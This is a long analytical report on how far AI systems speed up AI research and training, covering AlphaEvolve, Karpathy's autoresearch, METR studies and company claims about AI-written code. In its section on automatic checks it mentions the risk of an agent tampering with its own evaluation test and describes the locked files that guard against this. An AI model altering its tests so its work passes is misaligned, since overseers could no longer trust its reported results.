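Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final training run for frontier models, counting hardware and energy, rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). They estimated this cost at $40 million for GPT-4. The estimate of about $390 million for GPT-4.5, released two years later, is based on cloud rental prices, which on average give costs about twice as high as their method. Half of that estimate is about 5 times the cost of GPT-4, which is close to the trend.

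The rise is not perfectly steady. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, which thinks OpenAI chose to focus more on training after pretraining and did not want to wait until it could scale that up. But OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from $5 billion to $9 billion in the same period, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. The smaller final run therefore doesn't show that frontier models were getting cheaper to build.

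### Why the savings go into larger runs

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, including compute for serving customers. That is roughly three times its 2025 budget. If AI made everything in such a budget 20 percent cheaper, OpenAI's spending would still triple, but it would buy 3.75 times as much as in 2025.

A company could instead build the same model for less and keep the difference. But if anyone can run a similar model at home within a year, that model soon stops earning much. A better model attracts customers, and the company can spend their payments on chips for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop from AI's work on research. It can speed up progress even if AI contributes no ideas. They also note that investors, not customers, still provide most of the money, so expectations about the next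 model can raise the budget before the current one has paid for itself.

Developers can also spend the savings on longer reasoning. Models usually solve more problems when they can write out more reasoning, and metacriticcapital argues that developers will give a model that is ten times cheaper ten times the tokens. They can then use reinforcement learning to train the next model on the successful attempts. The argument is plausible for tasks with an automatic check, such as programming. metacriticcapital is less sure that a thousandfold fall in cost would leave enough interesting things to discover.

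Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on research, with $200 million for salaries, $720 million for experiments and other development compute, and $80 million for final runs. These figures, and those that follow, are invented but realistic. AI does half of the salaried work, which saves $100 million. It also avoids 15 percent of the development compute, saving $108 million, and cuts the cost of the final runs by 20 percent, saving $16 million. The agents cost $40 million to run, so the net saving is $184 million, or about 18 percent of the research budget.

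That saving is close to the 20 percent in the popular projection, but the final runs account for only $16 million of it. The result depends heavily on the price of AI labour. The saving would disappear if the agents used $224 million of compute, or 28 percent of the company's previous compute spending.

The company could also keep its budget at $1 billion, the same as the year before, and reinvest the $184 million it saves. If it spreads that money evenly, it can do about 1.23 times as much of everything, including a final run with 1.23 times the effective compute. If it puts all of it into the final runs, it spends $248 million on them instead of $80 million. With the 20 percent gain in efficiency, their effective compute is 3.9 times what it was.

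## Savings measured in training code at Google and in nanochat

Google has published the clearest measured case of an AI system making its own successors cheaper to train. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, May 2025) describes a coding agent of the same name that runs on Google's Gemini models. The agent made one piece of Gemini's training code 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, far less than a saving of 20 percent in each generation.

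### How AlphaEvolve works

A person first supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator, a script that runs a program, checks that its output is correct and gives it a score. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, list the program and the evaluator as the only two inputs a customer needs. The system then repeats four steps:

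1. It picks some of the best programs so far and puts them into a prompt, along with the instructions.
2. Two Gemini models propose changes to the code. The faster one, Flash, produces a wide range of ideas, and the stronger one, Pro, produces fewer but better ones.
3. The evaluator compiles, runs and scores each new version.
4. The correct versions with the highest scores join the stored programs and can seed the next round.

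According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system also preserves some variety among the stored programs, for example in their length, because they could otherwise all become small variations on one idea. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. Gemini does not change during the search, and it benefits only when engineers put the winning program into the code that trains or runs the next version.

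### Why 23 percent became 1 percent

AlphaEvolve improved a kernel, a small program that performs one type of calculation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices, which are large tables of numbers. A chip's fastest memory can't hold a whole matrix, so the kernel splits the job into smaller blocks, and its speed depends on how it splits the job. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to split it.

The kernel's share of the training time, f, can be found from the formula for the total saving, f(1 − 1/k). If the kernel ran 1.23 times as fast, its time fell by 1 − 1/1.23 = 18.7 percent. To save 1 percent of the total, it must have taken 1/18.7 = 5.3 percent of the training time. (If "23 percent" means that the kernel's time fell by 23 percent, its share was 4.3 percent.) Because the 1 percent is rounded, the true share could be from about 2 to 8 percent. At a share of 5 percent, eliminating the kernel's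 running time entirely would shorten training by only 5 percent.

AlphaEvolve could work on other kernels too, but to cut training time by 19 percent, it would have to speed up every part of the run as much as it did this one. Alexander Novikov, one of the developers, told VentureBeat that the team looks for critical pieces where a speedup will have the most impact. If it succeeds, speeding up the remaining pieces will have less impact.

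On a budget like the one Epoch AI reconstructed for OpenAI in 2024, a 1 percent saving on the final training runs is worth about $5 million. If experiments and other development work used the same kernel equally heavily, the saving could approach $50 million, which would easily justify the effort. But even before AI did much of the research, the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling by a factor of three a year, or about 1 percent every three days.

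AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing power, and Google had been using it for more than a year when it announced the result. This saves more computing power than the faster kernel, unless training Gemini takes more than 70 percent of Google's total. However, the rule applies to everything Google runs, so only part of the recovered power goes to building models.

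The third benefit was saving engineers' time. Google DeepMind says that optimizing a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. If Google's engineers would have found similar code a few weeks later without AI, then AI brought the 1 percent saving forward by those weeks, and the lasting gain is the time the engineers could spend on other work.

### How often a kernel can get 23 percent faster

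A kernel can only be sped up until it reaches its chip's maximum speed, and nobody outside Google knows how close the Gemini kernel was to that limit at the start. If it started at 50 percent of the limit, AlphaEvolve raised it to about 62 percent. Two more speedups by the same factor would bring it to 93 percent, and another would exceed the limit. The first speedup saved 1.0 percent of the original training time, and the next two would save 0.8 and 0.7 percent. On that assumption, the first speedup achieved more than a third of the total saving possible from this kernel.

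Work on other chips suggests that matrix multiplication has limited room left for improvement. *CUDA-L2* (2025) used a language model and reinforcement learning to write matrix-multiplication kernels for Nvidia's A100 chip. The kernels ran 22.0 percent faster than the standard routine in PyTorch, a widely used programming library for AI. The gain was smaller over better existing code, at 19.2 percent over Nvidia's own library and 11.4 percent over the version of that library that tunes itself automatically. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that changing only how the kernel divides the matrices cut running time by 6.55 percent on Huawei's Ascend chips.

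Gains can be larger for less common calculations. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes Meta's system for writing kernels, which made production workloads 1.5 to 2 times faster. In one case, the system combined a matrix multiplication with the step that follows, so that intermediate results could stay in fast memory. A human expert might have had the same idea, but finding block sizes that make it work takes a lot of trial and error.

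Developers can get around the ceiling in two ways. First, they can change the calculation so that the chip has less to do. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, known since 1969. Google DeepMind does not claim that this makes Gemini cheaper to train. Second, developers can buy new chips. Each new chip or model design needs new kernels, which are somewhat inefficient at first, and AI can remove that inefficiency. These savings recur but don't accumulate, because the new kernels replace the old ones.

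Google's later reports fit this pattern. In December 2025, Google Cloud was still citing the same figures of 23, 1 and 0.7 percent. A year after the first announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next AI chips. The agent had also taken two days instead of months to find better rules for what to discard from a cache, a small, fast store for data that a computer is likely to need again. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. Google has shown that AlphaEvolve can improve many systems, but not that its gains in training compound.

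Klarna, a Swedish payments company, gained much more from the same tool. AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks and doubled the speed of one of Klarna's largest training pipelines, while also improving the model's quality. Google published this customer's claim in its marketing, so it is probably one of the best results. It is still plausible, because a payments company has had less reason than Google to fully optimize its training code.

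### Nanochat

OpenAI's GPT-2 has become a standard target for people who want to make training cheaper, because its abilities are well known and anyone can now afford to match them. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, maintains nanochat, a free program that trains a small chat model from scratch. Contributors compete to exceed GPT-2's score on a set of tests in the shortest training time. According to the documentation hosted by Mintlify, changes should work across models of different depths (numbers of layers) and not be "too esoteric or hacky".

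Karpathy can train a model of this level for about 1 percent of what OpenAI paid in 2019, according to metacriticcapital. METR (2026) cites two more careful analyses of the same period. Hans Gundlach estimates that the cost fell about 75-fold, and Parker Whitfill finds that training on the same hardware became 707 times faster. Whitfill's figure matches the 700-fold fall that Cunningham and colleagues report.

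In both analyses, the number of calculations needed fell by a factor of only 1.6 or 1.7 a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years. The rest of Whitfill's 707-fold improvement, a factor of roughly 17 to 26, came from doing the calculations faster, for instance with less precise arithmetic and better kernels. That part is limited by the chip's maximum speed, so the past rate of improvement is a poor guide to what agents can still gain on the same hardware.

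In March 2026 Karpathy let an AI agent work on nanochat by itself, using a small set of files he called autoresearch. One file prepares the data, and the agent is not allowed to edit it. Another contains about 630 lines of code for the model and training procedure, which the agent can edit. A person describes the research strategy in a third. The agent edits the code, trains a model, checks the loss, keeps or discards the change, and starts again.

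According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent ran for about two days and tried roughly 700 changes to a 12-layer model. About 20 of them lowered the loss. Karpathy then applied these to a 24-layer model, and they still worked. The time to reach GPT-2's level fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11 percent. freeCodeCamp gives the same number of experiments and successes, but metacriticcapital says the run took three days.

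The agent therefore failed 97 percent of the time, and each successful change made training only about 0.6 percent faster on average. Together, the successful changes made training 1.12 times as fast. At the average pace since 2019, people took about six weeks to achieve the same speedup. Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand, so the agent was not just fixing careless work. But a second two-day run might not cut training time by another 11 percent, since the first had already found the easiest changes.

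Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of automatic model-tuning methods that companies such as Google and Microsoft have used for years. Fortune (2026) explains that those methods mostly try random or evolutionary variations, whereas Karpathy's agent can read research papers and form hypotheses about what to change. Karpathy replied that neural architecture search, one of the main AutoML methods, was not nearly as powerful. Still, some of the changes the agent keeps are ones an older search method could have tried. A chart from the autoresearch repository, which Garry's List reproduces, covers a separate run with 83 experiments and 15 successes, including halving the amount of data the model processes at each step and raising a learning rate from 0.6 to 0.8.

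Modest changes can add up to a large speedup. METR's note classifies all 77 records in the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar contest that began in May 2024. By March 2026, 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Changes that METR rates as shallow or moderate, such as adopting a newly released library, account for a factor of about 21, and deeper ideas for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

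Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent, always together with a person. METR rates none of the four as deep. One agent, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months without any human contributor spotting it. METR cautions that four records are too few to show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's, because a random sample of recent human records would look much the same. Nobody has disclosed how often the agents failed or how much compute they used, so the records don't show whether the agents were cheaper than people.

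### What Anthropic's 52-fold speedup measures

Claude Mythos Preview averaged a speedup of about 52-fold on Anthropic's training-code task, far larger than any of these speedups. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speedup of real training. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

The original code must have had enormous room for improvement. If the fastest version does the same calculations as the original on the same chips, the original can't have used more than 1/52, or about 2 percent, of the chips' maximum speed. If Claude also removed unnecessary calculations, the original may have used the chips better, but then much of its computation was unnecessary. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run is unlikely to leave that much waste in it.

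| Task | Speedup | Starting code |
|---|---|---|
| *CUDA-L2*, matrix multiplication | 1.11-fold | Nvidia's self-tuning library |
| Autoresearch, nanochat | 1.12-fold | Program that Karpathy had tuned by hand |
| AlphaEvolve, Gemini kernel | 1.23-fold | Kernel that Google used to train Gemini |
| AlphaEvolve, Klarna | 2-fold | Training pipeline of a payments company |
| Anthropic's task, April 2026 | 52-fold | Test code with a great deal of room for improvement |

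The systems and tasks differ, so the table doesn't rank the systems' abilities. It does suggest that the size of the gain depends heavily on the quality of the existing code. The companies closest to the frontier have some of the most carefully optimized code, so they should expect gains nearer the top of the table for the parts they have already worked on.

Anthropic's task is more useful for comparing models with one another, because they all start from the same code. Going from 3-fold to 52-fold in eleven months is a large improvement in this skill, though some of it may reflect knowledge rather than ingenuity. METR points out that models may have seen tricks from the speedrun in their training data, and the same could be true here. The comparison with people is incomplete, since Anthropic gives a figure only for four to eight hours of a skilled person's work, not for a week or a month.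 Because the goal is fixed, the task doesn't test whether Claude can find the part of a real training run that is worth speeding up.

### From small models to frontier runs

Nearly all these experiments use small models. The speedrun's model has 124 million weights, whereas METR puts frontier models at more than 100 billion, so a saving would have to carry over to a model at least 800 times as large to apply to frontier training.

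*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested how savings depend on scale. The researchers, most of them at MIT, took a modern transformer, reversed the improvements made since 2017 one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute, and together they increased training efficiency by less than a factor of 10. They saved about the same proportion of compute at every model size the researchers tried. This suggests that the usual small improvements don't disappear as models grow, which is encouraging for agents that tune small models, but the largest model tested had only 29 million weights.

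The savings also overlapped. When the researchers combined all the changes they had tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, efficiency rose 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Karpathy measured his 11 percent with all 20 changes in place, so it already accounts for any overlap. But multiplying the results of several agent runs, or of several papers, will probably overestimate the total.

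The largest gains, by contrast, grew with scale. The transformer needed about an eighth of the compute that an LSTM did to reach an easy target, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. The researchers extrapolate that at 2023 compute levels, switching to transformers made training 352 times as efficient. Together with a better balance between model size and data, the switch accounts for 88 percent of the progress they reconstructed, measured in doublings of efficiency.

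An agent that tests its ideas only on small models could miss changes like these. For example, the old rule for balancing model size and data and the improved one recommend nearly the same thing at small scale, and the difference becomes important only for much larger models. An agent that keeps whatever lowers the loss of a 12-layer model within a few minutes would have seen almost no benefit from the new rule and moved on. The researchers add that some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better.

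This limits how much AI can speed up progress by taking over the small improvements. The study estimates that overall efficiency grew about 2.1-fold a year, with small improvements accounting for 12 percent of the gain, again counted in doublings. If AI doubled the pace of those improvements and affected nothing else, the yearly gain would rise to about 2.3-fold. The estimate is rough because it depends on a long extrapolation, stops in 2023, and leaves out reinforcement learning and most improvements in data. Agents may also find an advance as important as the transformer, but these experiments don't show them doing so.

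Some ideas from small contests do reach large models. The speedrun's third record introduced Muon, an optimizer that adjusts a model's weights in a new way. Developers later used it to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. People, rather than AI systems, developed Muon, which METR classifies as a breakthrough.

### Why automatic checks favour this work

AlphaEvolve and autoresearch both rely on a test that is cheap, quick and objective. For a kernel, the test checks whether the output is correct and measures how long it takes to run. The language model can therefore be wrong most of the time, as long as the test catches its mistakes. If a person had needed ten minutes to judge each idea instead, reviewing the 700 changes to nanochat would have taken almost 120 hours, and reviewing Klarna's 6,000 programs would have taken 1,000. metacriticcapital similarly argues that everyone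 already knows how to build and recognize GPT-2, so an agent only has to make it cheaper.

The agent must not be able to tamper with the test. *SLAI T-Rex* gives its agent an accuracy test that the agent can read but not change. For the same reason, autoresearch protects the file that prepares the data. Even without tampering, a few of 700 changes will lower the loss slightly by luck, and an agent that keeps every apparent improvement will keep some of these. Testing the kept changes on a larger model, as Karpathy did, helps to identify the lucky ones.

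Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI gets much better at this sort of optimization but not at every kind of algorithmic improvement. The remaining kinds would then slow the whole loop. Research on a new training method is harder to automate partly because the decisive test, a full training run, can take so much time or money. Even for nanochat, 700 full training runs of 1.8 hours each would take more than seven weeks run one after another, which is why the agent worked on a smaller model. At the estimated $390 million for GPT-4.5's final run, 700 trials would cost $273 billion.

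## How much of the work AI does at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

AlphaEvolve and autoresearch depend on automatic scores, but most of the work at a frontier company can't be scored this way. To estimate how much of that work AI does, the companies count lines of code, survey their staff and rate their own projects. In 2026 Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code, and researchers there thought AI had multiplied their output by about four. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic did not believe AI had made its research twice as fast. These claims can all be true because the share of code AI writes, a person's output and the speed of a whole research programme are different quantities.

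### Code and staff estimates at Anthropic

Anthropic reported that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines that staff merged into the company's production code, meaning lines in finished changes added to the shared codebase. This count leaves out scripts and experimental code. With those included, Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90 percent or more. Even for production code, 80 percent is probably too low, because the system that credits lines to Claude misses some and the remaining lines include files that other software generates automatically.

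In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code per person per day as in 2024. Output had been flat from 2021 to 2024, then reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic says the figure describes "the typical engineer", but METR points out that it is total code divided by the number of contributors. A few people with very high output could raise that average while the median engineer's output changed much less.

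Anthropic concedes that the 8-fold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, though not all agree. METR's *Notes* describe a test with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, in which the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests.

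In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, which they were already using internally. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

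In an earlier Anthropic survey, about Claude Opus 4.6, the median answer was 2-fold and answers ranged from 1.3-fold to 8-fold. The range is so wide that respondents probably had very different jobs or understood the question differently. Amodei's estimate for the whole company was much lower. In a February 2026 podcast interview, he guessed that coding models sped up its work by 15 to 20 percent in total, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, recommends larger surveys with better-framed questions and finer answer options.

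### The research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as coding. It uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides the work of a frontier company into more than sixty tasks and rates AI's contribution to each from 0 to 5. At level 0 AI adds nothing. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. At level 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI's researchers call their ratings "quite subjective".

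Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at level 3. None was at level 5, where an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without a person, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

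Claude models did the rating, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and that there is no standard method. The records also contain the requests that researchers typed, but usually not the thinking that led to them. If the models overstate Claude's share of the work equally every month, the rise since February is still informative.

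The index can also jump when the work changes little. Suppose a quarter of the tasks needed slightly too much correction in February to count as led, but by August needed slightly less and did count. The index would rise from 0 to 25 percent, although staff might have saved only a few hours. When those tasks had earlier gone from level 0 to level 3, staff might have saved most of their time on them, yet the index would not have moved. The 26 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how much human labour AI has replaced.

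Anthropic also disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August. The figure measures how much AI labour the company uses, not what that labour achieves.

### Google and OpenAI

Google says that AI generates 75 percent of its new code. The company also makes a search engine, an email service and a phone operating system, so much of that code has nothing to do with building Gemini. The percentage is also not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because companies can differ in what they count as new code and in how they credit a line that AI wrote and an engineer then changed.

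OpenAI has mostly described what kinds of work its models do, not how much. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said early versions had helped debug the model's own training, manage its deployment and interpret its test results. Part of the self-improvement loop therefore runs within a single generation of model. Such help can shorten the last stages of development but comes too late to affect decisions made before training began.

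In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The futurist Ramez Naam interpreted data in the same announcement less favorably. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help on 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate fell to 80 percent on tasks of about 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than their average for the first seven months of the year. On METR's coding benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about three hours. Naam concludes that real AI research at OpenAI is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks suggest.

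The data don't contradict OpenAI's claim, because an intern works under direction and Naam counts only successes without intervention. People may also intervene because they changed their minds, not because the agent failed. And if researchers give better models harder tasks, the success rate can stay flat while the models improve. Still, an agent that needs help this often can't run a project alone for weeks.

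In Anthropic's comparable data, a Claude model judges whether an agent clearly succeeded at what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. The two companies use different tasks and judges, so the contrast is weak evidence that Claude is the better researcher.

| Company and date | Figure | What it counts |
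|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80 percent | Merged production code that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | About 8-fold | Lines merged per person per day, compared with 2024 |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | About 4-fold | Median staff estimate of their own output, compared with no AI |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26 percent | AI research and development that Claude "leads" |
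| Google, 2026 | 75 percent | New code that AI generates |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | "Research intern" | Well-defined tasks of a few days, under human direction |

### From a share of code to the speed of research

Suppose a project takes people 100 days. AI then does 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast, in 8 days. People do the other 20 days' worth at their old speed, so the project takes 28 days and finishes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could finish at most 5 times as fast.

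This calculation needs the share of the original working time that AI has taken over, which none of the companies has published. A share of code gives a much smaller speedup than an equal share of working time. If coding took half of the 100 days and AI writes 80 percent of the code, AI takes over only 40 days of work. If it does that work ten times as fast, the project takes 64 days and runs 1.6 times as fast. This assumes that every line takes equally long to write. If the 20 percent of lines that people still write are the difficult ones, and used to take half the coding time, the project runs only 1.3 times as fast.

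Measuring AI's contribution as a share of tasks has another problem, because AI changes which tasks people take on. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic had put this work off and was unlikely to assign anyone to it for that long, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of its most important work. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog dismisses the "fraction of work done by AIs" as a measure for this reason. Redwood Research has also guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

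Uplift (how many times more a person produces with AI) avoids some of these problems if the question is about valuable output rather than volume. But it doesn't measure the speed of the whole research programme, because faster researchers still share the same chips. If everyone worked 3.6 times as fast, research would go about 2.0 times as fast under Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55. Overall AI progress, which also depends on larger training runs, would be only about 1.7 times as fast. So an AI system that does most of the work ten times faster could have a fairly modest effect on the pace of progress.

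*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track several such quantities, because benchmarks may not reflect automation in practice. One is the capital share of research spending, which should rise if computing power replaces researchers. The share could also rise because a company buys more chips for experiments, so interpreting it would require a breakdown of how the chips are used.

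### Trials and surveys outside the companies

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. It randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, so developers could not limit their use of AI to tasks where they expected it to help. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

The trial is now out of date as a measurement of AI's usefulness. The developers used models from the generation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came before agents that could work alone for hours, and METR attributes part of the effect to the developers' inexperience with AI. The gap between the developers' impressions and their measured times is still relevant, because many later estimates of uplift come from asking people.

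As AI became more useful, developers became so reluctant to work without it that METR could no longer measure uplift by repeating the trial. A trial limited to developers willing to work without AI would tend to exclude those who benefit most from it, and so underestimate the average uplift.

METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared that with the time the person actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR treats these figures as an upper bound on the productivity gain. The transcripts cover only work that people chose to give to Claude, including some they might never have done by hand, and leave out the rest of the working day.

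In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work. They estimated 2-fold for March 2026 and 1.3-fold for March 2025, and forecast 2.5-fold for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew about the trial. The estimate for March 2025 is a reason for doubt, since METR measured a slowdown with the tools of that period, although in different people. Anthropic's 4-fold estimate also comes from March 2026. Its researchers had a stronger model, but its survey also measured the amount of work rather than its value.

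Unlike these studies, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tests whether AI can do research well without guidance. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have seen the answers in their training data. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they fit the companies' own accounts, in which AI is much better at carrying out research than at judging it.

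### Whether eight times the code means twice the output

Anthropic's 8-fold figure comes from records rather than memory, so it could be a better starting point than a survey. In a July 2026 note for METR, the researcher Thomas Kwa used the figure to argue that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His estimate is about 2.5-fold. This is his own view, and some of his colleagues disagree.

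Kwa starts with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = codeᵝ × other workᵝ′, where β′ = 1 − β.

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If the amount of code rises 8-fold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^β. Kwa assumes that coding took half of the time, so output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

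The formula also assumes that researchers go on spending half their time on coding. In reality that share would change, depending on how well code can replace other work. Economists describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is low when two kinds of work need each other and high when one can stand in for the other. Kwa worked out how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times the code at each value of σ:

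| σ | Speedup of coding per hour | Share of time spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17 percent | 2.75-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50 percent | 2.83-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83 percent | 2.91-fold |

The uplift hardly changes with σ, because a larger speedup of coding goes with a lower value of extra code. These two effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which happens to be close to Anthropic's figure. If code output rose 20-fold, the uplift would depend much more on σ.

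The result is much more sensitive to β. If coding took a third of researchers' time before AI, the uplift is the cube root of 8, or 2-fold, and if it took less, the uplift is smaller. With β at 70 percent, the uplift would be 4.3-fold. Kwa's 50 percent is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says that a more thorough analysis should vary it. Anthropic could determine β from records of how its researchers spent their time in 2024.

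The argument also assumes that the new code is as valuable as the old. In one version, Kwa relaxes this assumption by letting AI speed up routine code much more than critical code. If 90 percent of coding time used to go to routine code, for instance, routine code became 9.4 times faster to write and critical code 2.1 times faster. The uplift in this version is between 2.33-fold and 2.66-fold.

AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Adjusting for the central estimate of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's 8-fold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2-fold. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise, because AI already wrote most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level. Longer code could fully explain the later rise to 8-fold only if the number of lines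 Claude used for the same work had roughly tripled in half a year.

Some of the code may be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, which nobody would have written by hand. His colleague Nate Rush suggests that AI code could be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it could have very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code, for which Kwa's formula would give an uplift of only 1.6-fold. People may also write more code because doing so with AI is fun, which would violate the model's assumption that they spend their time on what they find most valuable.

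Other omissions lower the estimated uplift. Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.83-fold to 3.2-fold.

On balance, the note makes an uplift of around 2-fold credible, but its claim of "above 2-fold" depends on guesses about working time and code quality. The 8-fold figure and the algebra can't replace measurements of those two quantities.

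Even Kwa's higher figure, a 2.83-fold uplift, is compatible with Anthropic's more cautious statements. In April 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its overall progress by "well short of" a factor of two. With Redwood Research's exponent, a 2.83-fold uplift makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed would require an uplift of about 3.5-fold. With Redwood Research's low exponent of 0.3, the same 2.83-fold uplift would make research only 1.4 times as fast.

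### Whether the remaining human work is shrinking

In the 100-day project example, making AI a hundred times faster at its part instead of ten times would raise the overall speedup only from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold. If people's share of the original work fell from 20 to 10 percent, the maximum possible speedup would double from 5-fold to 10-fold. The future speedup therefore depends heavily on whether AI can take over the work that people still do.

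The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that much of this work will be hard to automate. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published by Interconnects in March 2026, he accepts that AI will become central to building AI and will make researchers far more productive. But he says a runaway loop also requires each model to improve its successor by more than the previous model did, without losing efficiency. He expects friction to prevent this and progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

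Lambert's first friction is that AI can automate only narrow research. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's loss, but a better score doesn't always make the model more useful to people. The best researchers make many ideas work together while tracking many measures. He recalls that people were excited about AutoML when he was a doctoral student, but it never changed his own job.

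Lambert also expects rapidly diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel. A researcher who goes from one agent to three or four gains a lot, but few people can think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. The last friction, which he considers minor, is organizational. People will keep competing over which projects get the chips, and a company is unlikely to hand billions of dollars of computing to agents alone.

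*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* acknowledges that AI might bypass the remaining human steps, such as bureaucracy, instead of performing them. Indian drug makers did something similar in the 1990s by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture medicines, but it took them years to reshape their industry.

Anthropic agrees that people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognizing dead ends, but disagrees that this will last. It suggests that research taste may be another skill that models lack for a time and then acquire. Its main evidence is a test using 129 moments from real Claude Code sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Anthropic gave a model only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared the answer with the researcher's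 choice. It rated the answer from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, as better 51 percent of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64 percent.

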